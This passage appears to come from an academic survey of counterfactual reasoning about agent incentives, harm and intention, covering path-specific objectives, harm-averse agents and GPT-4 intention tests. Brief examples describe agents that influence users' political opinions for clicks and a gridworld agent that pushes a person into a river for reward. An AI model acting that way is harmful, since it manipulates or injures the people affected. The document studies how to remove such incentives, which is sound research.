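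Everitt and colleagues focus mostly on criteria that use only the graph. For an instrumental control incentive on X, the criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. This path is necessary. Without it, either the decision does not affect X, so X_d equals X for every value of the noise, or X does not affect the utility, so changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every value of the noise, so there is no incentive, whatever the equations or couplings.

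Conversely, they prove that if there is such a path, at least one model with that graph has an incentive. Carey builds the model by letting each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. No test that uses the graph alone can therefore be sharper, but the particular model a designer cares about may still have no incentive. The graph of the pneumonia example has the path D → W → Z → U, so the criterion allows an incentive on antibiotics for every value of q, including 0.2, where there is none.

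To find where response incentives are possible, we delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot help the agent, given its other observations. A response incentive on X is possible if a directed path from X to the decision remains. In the university example, we delete the arrow from gender, which leaves gender with no path to the decision. Race still has a path through the high school, but that path also disappears if the university hides the high school from the program.

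Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it. In the pneumonia example, it exists for every coupling except the monotone one, at the end of the range. That suggests that exceptions are rare in the sense of the causal hierarchy theorem, but researchers are more likely to assume the monotone coupling than any other.

A verdict that no incentive is possible is more robust, provided that the graph is right. But in the example with equal halves, a researcher who draws an arrow only where a trial would find a difference, a habit De Lara described, would leave out the arrow from race to high school. She would conclude that no response incentive on race is possible, which is wrong if the XOR model is true. Under Carey's rule for drawing arrows, the XOR model has that arrow and the noise model does not, so two models that no experiment can distinguish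 have different graphs.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the causal relationships often follow from choices the designers made. This is a good answer for some arrows, because the university knows which facts its program receives and how it scores predictions. But whether race affects which school a student attends is a fact about the world outside the program, and the designers have to find it out.

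A graph can establish that an incentive is absent. When the graph allows an incentive, the examples suggest that both its presence and its strength can depend on the coupling. By contrast, Carey thinks that cross-world quantities may not matter much as long as we use only graphs to decide whether an incentive is present, and that the difficulty arises when somebody wants to measure its strength.

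### Tasks without the ambiguity

In many tasks, experiments can settle whether there is an instrumental control incentive. The recommendation program is an example, here with invented figures. After political posts, 70 per cent of users hold polarised opinions, and after apolitical posts, 50 per cent do. Polarised users click on political posts 80 per cent of the time, and other users 40 per cent of the time. Everyone clicks on apolitical posts half the time.

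Political posts get clicks 68 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4), so showing them is the optimal policy. If users saw political posts but had the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, the figure would be 60 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). This 8-point drop means there is an incentive to influence opinions. The 60 per cent comes from the mediation formula, so it does not depend on how a user's two possible opinions are coupled.

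The coupling matters in the pneumonia example because pneumonia is again a recanting witness. Since the noise variables in these models are independent, Avin and colleagues' rule implies that an incentive can be ambiguous only where there is such a witness.

A more detailed model may contain a recanting witness that a simpler one leaves out. Suppose the choice of posts changes how much time users spend on the platform, and this time affects both their opinions and their clicks. Time spent is then a recanting witness for opinions. The simple model is no longer Markovian because it omits time spent, so the 8 points may be wrong. Adding time spent makes the graph correct, but experiments may not be able to determine the resulting incentive.

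### Value of information and value of control

Two older concepts from the study of decisions avoid the problem. A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. It has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing that variable's equation.

Both compare the best expected utility in one situation with the best in another. Each figure is an average within a single world, so the coupling does not matter. The definition of value of control allows the new equation to use the variable's own noise, but this does not make the coupling matter. The noise is independent of everything else in the model, so it gives the agent only a source of random numbers, and an agent that maximises expected utility can do as well without them.

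In both models of the example with equal halves, learning a student's race would not help a program that cannot see her school. In the pneumonia example, utility is already at its maximum, so controlling antibiotics has no value under any coupling. An instrumental control incentive can therefore exist on a variable that the agent would gain nothing by controlling freely, because the incentive covers losses in utility as well as gains.

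The coupling does affect the value of learning how each patient would respond to the drug, which nobody can yet measure. Suppose that the program's only aim is to avoid pneumonia. Without this information, its best policy is to withhold the drug, and 50 per cent of patients get pneumonia. If a test revealed each patient's response, the program could give the drug to the patients who get pneumonia only without it. That would prevent pneumonia in a share q − 0.2 of all patients, which could be zero or 30 per cent. A company deciding whether to develop the test would want to know this share but could not learn it from trials of the drug. Once the test existed, researchers could count the patients of each kind.

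Value of control has a different weakness. It counts variables that the agent cannot affect, which led Carey and colleagues to look for a replacement. A chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns on the next move, even if it has no way to do so. Instrumental control incentives exclude such cases by considering only what the agent can affect through its own decision. Identifying those effects requires the second world, in which the agent decides differently.

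A researcher who wanted to use only testable quantities could ask separately whether the decision changes how often X takes each value and whether setting X changes the utility. For antibiotics, the answer to both is yes, whatever q is. But this test misses an influence that cancels out, as when a drug causes pneumonia in some patients and prevents it in equally many others.

### Training an agent to ignore a path

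Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to remove unwanted instrumental control incentives over parts of the environment that they call delicate, such as a user's political beliefs. It is hard to write down a reward for having the right beliefs, and a program that set out to change them could do harm, so they propose to give the program no reason to influence a user's beliefs.

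The designers replace the ordinary objective with a path-specific one. To score an action, they calculate the utility that would follow if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action, while everything else responded to the action chosen. The program gets no credit for what it achieves by changing the delicate variables, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them in the model it learns from. It may still change them as a side effect.

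In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If it makes random moves a tenth of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way. Only the agent's errors are random in this example, so there is no coupling to choose.

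Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, except for effects within one time step, experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects. In a longer task, the agent's first action changes ordinary parts of the environment, and these in turn affect both the later delicate variables and the reward. They are recanting witnesses. (The paper's statement of Avin and colleagues' condition has a negation the wrong way round, but its example of such a variable is correct.)

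Here the coupling does affect behaviour. Suppose the hospital treats doctors' use of antibiotics as delicate, takes "no drug" as the default action, and gives the program an extra 0.3 for the drug's benefits. Under the ordinary objective, the drug scores 1.3 and withholding it scores 1, so the program gives the drug. Under the path-specific objective, the drug scores 1.3 − q, because patients who get pneumonia only with the drug are scored as if they went without antibiotics. The program then gives the drug if q is below 0.3 and withholds it if q is above 0.3. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore train programs that treat patients differently because they assumed different couplings, and no trial could show that either coupling was wrong.

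Farquhar and colleagues suggest several remedies. In a simulated environment, designers can assume that the relevant potential responses are independent, because they write the simulator. In some cases, milder assumptions may be enough to put bounds on the effect. They also list three ways to approximate the values that the delicate variables would have had:

- Simulate them under a default policy that the designers trust.
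- Use a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop by themselves.
- Keep them fixed at their current values.

All three remove the incentive, since the values no longer depend on the agent's action, and the designers can calculate the scores without choosing a coupling. But the scores can differ from those of the original objective. If the hospital draws each patient's antibiotics at random, at the 50 per cent rate that holds without the drug, then giving the drug scores 1.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 and withholding it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it assumes that nobody gets antibiotics, because nobody has them at the start, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5. The program gives the drug in both cases, whereas the exact objective with independent responses would have made it withhold the drug. The random draw causes this error because it makes antibiotics independent of who has pneumonia, even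 for patients who receive the default action.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the approximations on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, and simulating a default policy did slightly better than the other two. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive protects people only if accidental influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues stress is hard to prove. Because the researchers wrote the rules by which preferences changed, the test doesn't show how well the approximations would match what real users would have preferred if they had seen something else.

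The thesis discusses the same difficulty for a program whose reward is the clicks users would have given after seeing harmless posts that did not change their opinions. Nobody can observe these clicks. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of recommendations. This requires assumptions about how opinions change and how clicks reflect them, and Carey considers these assumptions natural.

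To limit side effects as well as deliberate influence, designers can penalise the agent for any change it makes to a variable, compared with a baseline policy. Carey calls the corresponding concept an impact incentive. It exists if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance, on average, from the value it would have had under the baseline with the same noise. This compares two responses of the same variable, so the coupling matters unless one response is certain. If the drug program gives everyone the drug and the baseline gives it to nobody, the share of patients whose pneumonia status changes is between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on the coupling.

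Carey suggests instead comparing the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Experiments can determine this divergence, but it is zero whenever the drug causes pneumonia in as many patients as it protects from it.

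## Counterfactual definitions of harm

A patient who gets pneumonia from a drug is worse off than she would have been without the drug, even if it protects many other patients. Most people would say that the drug harmed her. This judgment fits what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off if nobody had performed it.

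In the 70/50 trial, the treatment harms the patients who recover only if untreated. Their share is q − 0.2, which is 0, 15 or 30 per cent under the three couplings in the earlier table. Since 30 per cent of treated patients fail to recover, the probability that the treatment harmed a patient in that group is 0, 50 or 100 per cent, respectively.

### A measure of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a number that a program can use. They choose a default action ā for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and a utility U for each outcome. If an action a led to outcome y, its harm is

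h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. The measure counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. Benefit is the same sum over the cases in which she would have done worse.

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues make the agent harm-averse by subtracting λ times the harm from its utility, so it needs 1 + λ units of benefit to offset each unit of harm.

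The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive, but they calculate a harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, because half of the allergic patients would have survived without treatment.

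Trial results would be consistent with either treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients. The rate for treatment 1 is zero because, by stipulation, it does nothing to the patients it fails to cure. The 10 per cent rate for treatment 2 also assumes that allergy is independent of the ability to survive the disease untreated. If only patients who would have died without treatment were allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only patients who would have survived were allergic, it would harm 20 per cent. Doctors who prefer treatment 1 are relying on what they know about how the treatments work.

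Sometimes the mechanism is known. In another example, Alice has invested $80, and the expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, but multiplies the investment by a smaller factor or, if it is more cautious, cancels it. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12. The coupling here follows from arithmetic, since twenty times the same investment earns twenty times the same return.

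### Agents that look only at outcomes

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that if an objective scores only actions and their actual outcomes, some change in the world could lead an agent maximising it to take a strictly harmful action, even after retraining. They assume that outcomes matter enough for the best result of one action to be better than the worst result of another. An agent that maximises the harm-averse objective using the true causal model never takes a strictly harmful action.

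Two hypothetical treatments, C and D, illustrate how the proof works. Each has a recovery rate of 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for no treatment. In one world, C harms nobody and D harms 15 per cent of patients. In the other, D harms nobody and C harms 15 per cent. Every trial has the same results in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes ranks C and D the same way in both. If the agent has to pick one, it may pick the more harmful treatment in at least one world.

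This works only if the default action is not among the agent's options. Otherwise, an objective that rewards only the default never leads to strict harm, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The theorem as stated omits this exception, but its proof avoids it by restricting the agent's options.

A harm-averse agent avoids the problem only because someone has given it the right model. If it had to learn from the same trials, it couldn't tell the two worlds apart either. So the theorem shows that outcomes don't determine harm, but it gives little reason to expect a program trained to reason counterfactually to cause less harm.

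Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is known. When it is unknown, they suggest using the largest harm the data allow. This guarantees that the agent never exceeds its chosen ratio of harm to benefit. But it also removes their original distinction between treatments 1 and 2, since the largest harm a trial allows is 20 per cent for both.

Harm is easier to estimate in some situations. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an expert helped by a program that offers a set of possible answers. The program can cause harm only in cases that the expert would have got right alone. Under the paper's assumptions, observational data determine or bound the average harm, so a user can choose the program's settings to keep that average below a limit.

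### Ninety per cent less harm

Richens and colleagues tested harm aversion on real data using a published model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms in schizoaffective patients, which other researchers had fitted to the results of several randomised trials. In the model, the average improvement is largest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They measure harm against taking no drug, and report that a dose below 19.3 mg can cause 90 per cent less harm than 19.3 mg while giving up only 2 per cent of the improvement.

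Putting the paper's published parameters into its formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Roughly one patient in 240 would do worse than without the drug. Because the expected harm is already so small at this dose, it takes a λ as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg.

The harm is so small because of two assumptions about patients:

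- The model adds a noise term to each patient's outcome, and the calculation gives it the same value with and without the drug, so it cancels. This is the "average plus noise" assumption that De Lara warned about.
- The only differences in how people respond to the drug come from the model's random effects. In a meta-analysis these usually describe differences between trials, but the calculation treats them as differences between patients.

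Suppose instead that the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) and is independent at the two doses. The expected harm at 19.3 mg is then about 7 points, more than a thousand times as large, and no trial that gives each patient one dose could rule this out. The recommended dose changes much less than the harm does, to about 18.5 mg for λ = 100.

### Defaults, preemption and failing to benefit

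The philosopher Ben Bradley has called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to rescue it using a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default utility.
2. There is an alternative action and a better outcome such that doing the one action rather than the other caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

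To decide what caused what, Beckers and colleagues imagine the alternative action and may hold some other variables at their actual values. This deals with preemption, where a second threat would have done the same damage. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack, so on the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball killed him. It did not, so they hold that variable fixed. Batman then lives if he has no heart attack, so on their account the heart attack harmed him.

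The default utility separates harm from failing to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the clubs. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is Robin without clubs, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default may include them. Similarly, withholding a waiter's tip may be harm in the United States but not in Europe. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They think it is useful that disagreements about harm can be expressed as disagreements about the default.

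In a third example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though hitting the other car would have injured him more. On their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the only alternative in the model was worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

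Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default, it causes no harm by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, so a researcher who wants to know whether the medicine harmed the patient can compare it with no medicine.

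They also object that a quantitative version of the rival definition compares each action with the best alternative for that patient. Treatment 1 then harms people who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. In Richens and colleagues' own model, each treatment harms 16 per cent of patients by this standard, although their measure was designed to distinguish the two.

Beckers and colleagues' definition applies to a case whose equations and noise are known, which is a reasonable assumption in the Batman and car examples. Applying it to a patient in the 70/50 trial would require knowing both the right default and the coupling. People can discuss which default is right, but they can't learn the coupling that way.

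### A dispute about treating patients

Watson and Beckers' example of a treatment decision came from a dispute over whether doctors should consider harm of this kind. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that they should. They imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent without it. The drug may not change whether anyone dies, or it may save 10 per cent and kill another 10 per cent. If it also relieves pain for a while, everyone would want it in the first case. In the second, a person in mild pain would refuse it, while someone in unbearable pain might accept the risk.

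Records of people who chose whether to take the drug can sometimes distinguish the two cases. If all of them survived, the drug must affect some people, because some people died in the trial, where it was assigned at random.

In their longer example, a drug for a deadly disease has the same trial results in women and men, with survival of 49 per cent with it and 21 per cent without it. The records of people who chose for themselves differ:

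| Share of each sex | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 19% | 49% |
| Took the drug and died | 51% | 21% |
| Declined it and survived | 21% | 21% |
| Declined it and died | 9% | 9% |

For both sexes, the people who declined the drug and lived make up the whole 21 per cent who would survive without it, so nobody who took it would have survived without it. Among women, 49 per cent would survive with the drug, and those who took it and lived make up 19 per cent. The other 30 per cent must be all the women who declined, so every one of them would have survived with the drug. The drug therefore harms no women and saves 28 per cent of them. Among men, those who took it and lived make up the whole 49 per cent who would survive with it, so no man who declined it would have survived with it. The drug saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent.

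Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation and that a man has a serious decision to make. They add that the figure for men gives researchers a reason to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors could withhold the drug from these men, 70 per cent of all men would survive.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". For the same men, they suppose that a cautious doctor treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times that of harm. The probabilities are 49 and 21 per cent, so she withholds the drug. If every doctor did this, 21 per cent of men would survive instead of 49. They can't see how that could be ethical.

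They also point out that the men's own preferences are the kind of marker Mueller and Pearl are looking for. Men who want the drug never survive without it, and men who don't want it never survive with it. A doctor who asks each man and follows his wishes therefore achieves the 70 per cent survival rate. She needs to know only the drug's average effect in each group, which she can work out from the trial and the records by subtraction.

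Their practical objection is that a trial and a set of records rarely describe the same population, and even two parts of one study may not. In the TARGET study of arthritis patients, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. Patients on lumiracoxib still had different outcomes in the two parts. Mueller and Pearl say they assume ideal studies and acknowledge that participant selection is a major problem in real trials.

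Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define harm without a coupling. In what they call the interventionist sense, a doctor harms a patient by giving a treatment whose expected result is worse than that of no treatment, given the features of the patient known to matter. They think this is closer to medical ethics, which asks doctors to meet a standard of due care. If trials show that two treatments are equally good, a doctor who prescribes either one has met that standard, even if some patients would have done better on the other.

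Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, claim to prove that the two ways of looking for harm always agree. The example above suggests why. The smallest harm consistent with a trial and records is the loss of survivors in any group, takers or decliners, for whom the drug lowers survival on average. So the data are enough to prove that the drug harms someone exactly when an interventionist would find a group that shouldn't get it.

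The agreement covers only harm that can be proved from the data. The data from the 70/50 trial are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from none to 30 per cent of patients, so a doctor who gives harm more weight than benefit still has to decide what to do about this possible harm.

### Counting harm more than benefit

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang study such preferences in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022). According to Sarvet and Stensrud, they interpret "first, do no harm" as a utility function that assigns more value to withholding a treatment from someone it would kill than to giving it to someone it would save. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that either decision saves one life. The asymmetry appears only because treating counts as doing something. If treatment were the default in the 70/50 trial, withholding it would harm between 20 and 50 per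 cent of patients, and the same principle would favour treating.

For some utilities, trials can settle whether to treat everyone. Changing q shifts the shares of all four kinds of patient by the same amount, with the helped and harmed shares moving in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction. The value of treating everyone therefore doesn't depend on q if the gains from treating a helped patient and a harmed patient add up to the same total as the gains from treating one patient of each other kind. This condition, called gain equality, holds if each harm cancels one benefit and treating the other patients gains nothing, but it fails if harm counts for more than benefit and treating the others still gains nothing.

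Suppose that a doctor counts each harm as three benefits. The gain from treating everyone in the 70/50 trial is then q − 3(q − 0.2), or 0.6 − 2q. This is positive if q is below 0.3 and negative if it is above. One way to choose without knowing q is to minimise the largest possible regret, the amount by which a decision falls short of the best one:

1. If q is 0.2, treating gains 0.2, so withholding the treatment has a regret of 0.2.
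2. If q is 0.5, treating loses 0.4, so treating has a regret of 0.4.
3. These are the worst cases for each decision, and 0.2 is smaller, so the doctor withholds the treatment.

Dawid and Senn object that she thereby accepts a recovery rate of 50 per cent instead of 70. If she counts each harm as equal to only two benefits, the largest regrets are 0.1 for treating and 0.2 for withholding, so she treats. If she could also choose patients by lot, she would treat a third of them under the rule with a weight of three. Sarvet and Stensrud note that minimising regret departs from classical decision theory, under which she would assign probabilities to the possible values of q and maximise expected utility.

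A stricter doctor might treat only if the gain is positive for every possible q. Watson and Beckers calculate the largest λ that meets this condition by dividing the average effect by the upper limit on harm. In the 70/50 trial, the largest λ is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, so each harm can count as at most 1.67 benefits. In the trial with survival rates of 49 and 21 per cent, the largest λ is 1.33.

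Tighter bounds on the share of people a treatment harms can change the decision to treat. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives sharp bounds on this share and methods for estimating them from data. In the earlier example, taking the gene into account raises the lower bound from zero to 15 per cent. A doctor who counts each harm as two benefits can then gain at most 0.05 by treating and may lose 0.1. To minimise regret, she would withhold the treatment she would have given without the gene information.

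If a doctor doesn't know whether her patient carries the gene, his chances of recovery are still 70 per cent with treatment and 50 per cent without. Dawid and Senn would say that what researchers learned about other people's genes gives her no reason to change her mind. A doctor who cares about counterfactual harm can reply that she has learned something about the risk she would be imposing. If she can test him, both sides would agree to treat carriers and leave the others untreated, and 85 per cent of patients would recover.

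## Intent and responsibility under rival models

Whether a treatment harmed a particular patient depends on the coupling, but the doctor may deserve the same blame under every coupling. People judging the doctor also ask what the doctor could have expected and was trying to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, show how to calculate answers to both questions using structural causal models. Other researchers have since used similar tools to describe the intentions of AI systems and to divide responsibility among several agents.

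### Blame as a difference between two probabilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from an agent's epistemic state. This consists of a probability for each combination of a causal model and a setting of its noise, and a utility for each way things could turn out. If taking action a instead of a′ costs the agent nothing extra, the blameworthiness of a for a bad outcome φ, relative to a′, is

max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))).

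If a′ would have cost the agent more, they multiply this by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is larger than any of the costs. A larger N makes cost count for less. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, a small N leaves Bob with little blame for Tom's death. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the largest of these values over all the alternatives.

The difference between the two probabilities can be calculated from interventional distributions alone. In the 70/50 trial, a doctor who withholds the treatment has a blameworthiness of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for a patient's failure to recover, if treating is no burden to her. A doctor who treats has a blameworthiness of 0, and neither figure depends on q. If q is 0.5, every treated patient who fails to recover would have recovered without the treatment, but their doctors still chose the option with the better odds.

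Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate cost by comparing worlds. They set the variables that measure cost to the values those variables would have under one action, and let everything else follow the agent's usual choice. This is a nested counterfactual, but if costs simply add to the rest of the utility, the calculation needs only average costs, which experiments can reveal.

Blameworthiness in this sense can be zero for someone who meant to kill and did. In a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands by, ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if he doesn't use the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died anyway, and Jones's blameworthiness is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, but they doubt that anyone could be certain of the backup plan in a similar story about an army ready to overturn an election. They treat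 blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

### Intention as a comparison of worlds

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in three steps:

1. An agent intended an action if she had a choice and expected the action to be at least as good as the alternatives. Each expected utility comes from a single world, so interventional distributions are enough.
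2. By doing a, she intends to affect a variable if some alternative would be at least as good once the variable had the value it would have under a. This compares worlds, because the agent does one thing and the variable behaves as if she had done another.
3. She intends a particular value of that variable if she thinks it possible under a and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. Interventional distributions are again enough.

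The second step sometimes has to fix several variables together. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. Guaranteeing one death would not make him give up the plan, but guaranteeing both would. The definition therefore allows a set of variables, but it excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set would do.

Whether an outcome counts as intended in a causal model depends on the alternatives the agent compares. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. It also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five others.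 If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the agent intends his death.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise this definition for AI agents, using a structural causal influence model interpreted as the agent's own view of the world. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if another policy would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed.

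One objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention is that its third step can pick an outcome the agent cannot influence. Suppose a program recommends videos and earns a reward for the time users spend watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward. The definition implies that the program intends only this outcome, although the program cannot put anyone to sleep.

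Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in certain settings of the noise. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold:

- The setting belongs to a set W in which we fix the outcome at the value it has under the agent's actual policy.
- With the outcome fixed in W, some alternative policy has at least the expected utility that the actual policy has in the unaltered world.
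- No smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

In the definition of intent, the expected utility of the actual policy is interventional, while the other terms compare worlds one setting at a time. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision made a difference to that outcome in that setting. They also prove that the graph must contain the same path from decision to utility that an instrumental control incentive requires.

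This definition is much finer, as the 70/50 trial shows. Suppose that a doctor cares only about recovery and that the noise has one value for each of the four kinds of patient. Withholding the treatment would be as good as giving it if the patients who recover only if treated were guaranteed to recover, so these are the patients whose recovery she intentionally causes. When a treated patient recovers, the probability that she intentionally caused it is q/0.7, which can be anywhere from 29 to 71 per cent, although she hoped that everyone would recover.

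### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers can rarely read an AI system's causal model directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. They describe the system as a rule that assigns a policy to every possible change in its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome in the relevant settings. They prove that this definition agrees with the first if the system chooses an optimal policy after every change and keeps its old policy only where that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

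Ward and colleagues' first example is a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, the program's reason for running right. A program trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved, so it passes their test for intending to get the coin.

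They then compared GPT-4's answers to pairs of prompts:

- A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 drops hints about a long yellow fruit. It stops if the user says "banana" and continues if the user says "apple".
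- When the instructions add that the user must say "monkey" first, GPT-4 hints at monkeys and moves on to bananas once the user has said the word.

By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to seek help, to say "banana" and to say "monkey", but not to say "apple".

The test gave a misleading result in a fourth comparison. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it changed the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to fix one outcome, that the user knew how to make C-4, but it may also have changed GPT-4's beliefs or goals.

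These demonstrations use a few prompts and report no success rates. They also test less than the formal definition requires. Saying that an ambulance is coming fixes the outcome at the same value in every case, which is an ordinary intervention. Such a test can show that an agent cares about an outcome, but not in which cases the agent intentionally causes it. The full test for the doctor would guarantee recovery to just those patients who recover only if treated, and no trial can identify them. Someone who wrote a simulator could run this test.

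### The agent's model or the judge's

Both definitions of intention need a model that includes the coupling. If that model is the agent's, the agent must have some belief about q.

Suppose a clinic offers the treatment from the 70/50 trial. It discharges patients if and only if they recover, and earns 1 for each discharge. Treating a patient costs 0.1, and the clinic would pay a fine of 0.3 for discharging anyone still ill. Treating everyone earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per patient and treating nobody earns 0.5, so the clinic treats everyone. Does it treat them in order to get them discharged?

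Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, we imagine that the clinic treats nobody but still discharges the patients it would have discharged with treatment. It earns 0.7 per patient, less a fine for a share q of them, which leaves 0.7 − 0.3q. The clinic intends to affect discharges if this is at least 0.6. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, we can fix discharges for just the patients who recover only if treated. The clinic then also keeps its income from patients who recover only if untreated, and earns 0.5 + 0.7q. As before, the noise has one value for each kind of patient. The table repeats the calculation for a fine of 0.6.

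| Clinic's belief about q | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, fine 0.3 | Ward and colleagues, fine 0.3 | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, fine 0.6 | Ward and colleagues, fine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64, yes | 0.64, yes | 0.58, no | 0.58, no |
| 0.35 | 0.595, no | 0.745, yes | 0.49, no | 0.64, yes |
| 0.50 | 0.55, no | 0.85, yes | 0.40, no | 0.70, yes |

The clinic behaves identically in every row and never pays a fine. Its managers may know the recovery rates perfectly without ever having thought about q. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's epistemic state cannot represent such managers, because it assigns a probability to every setting of the noise, and those probabilities always imply a value of q. For real people, and perhaps for AI systems, we would often have to invent the belief about q. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent language models use a causal model.

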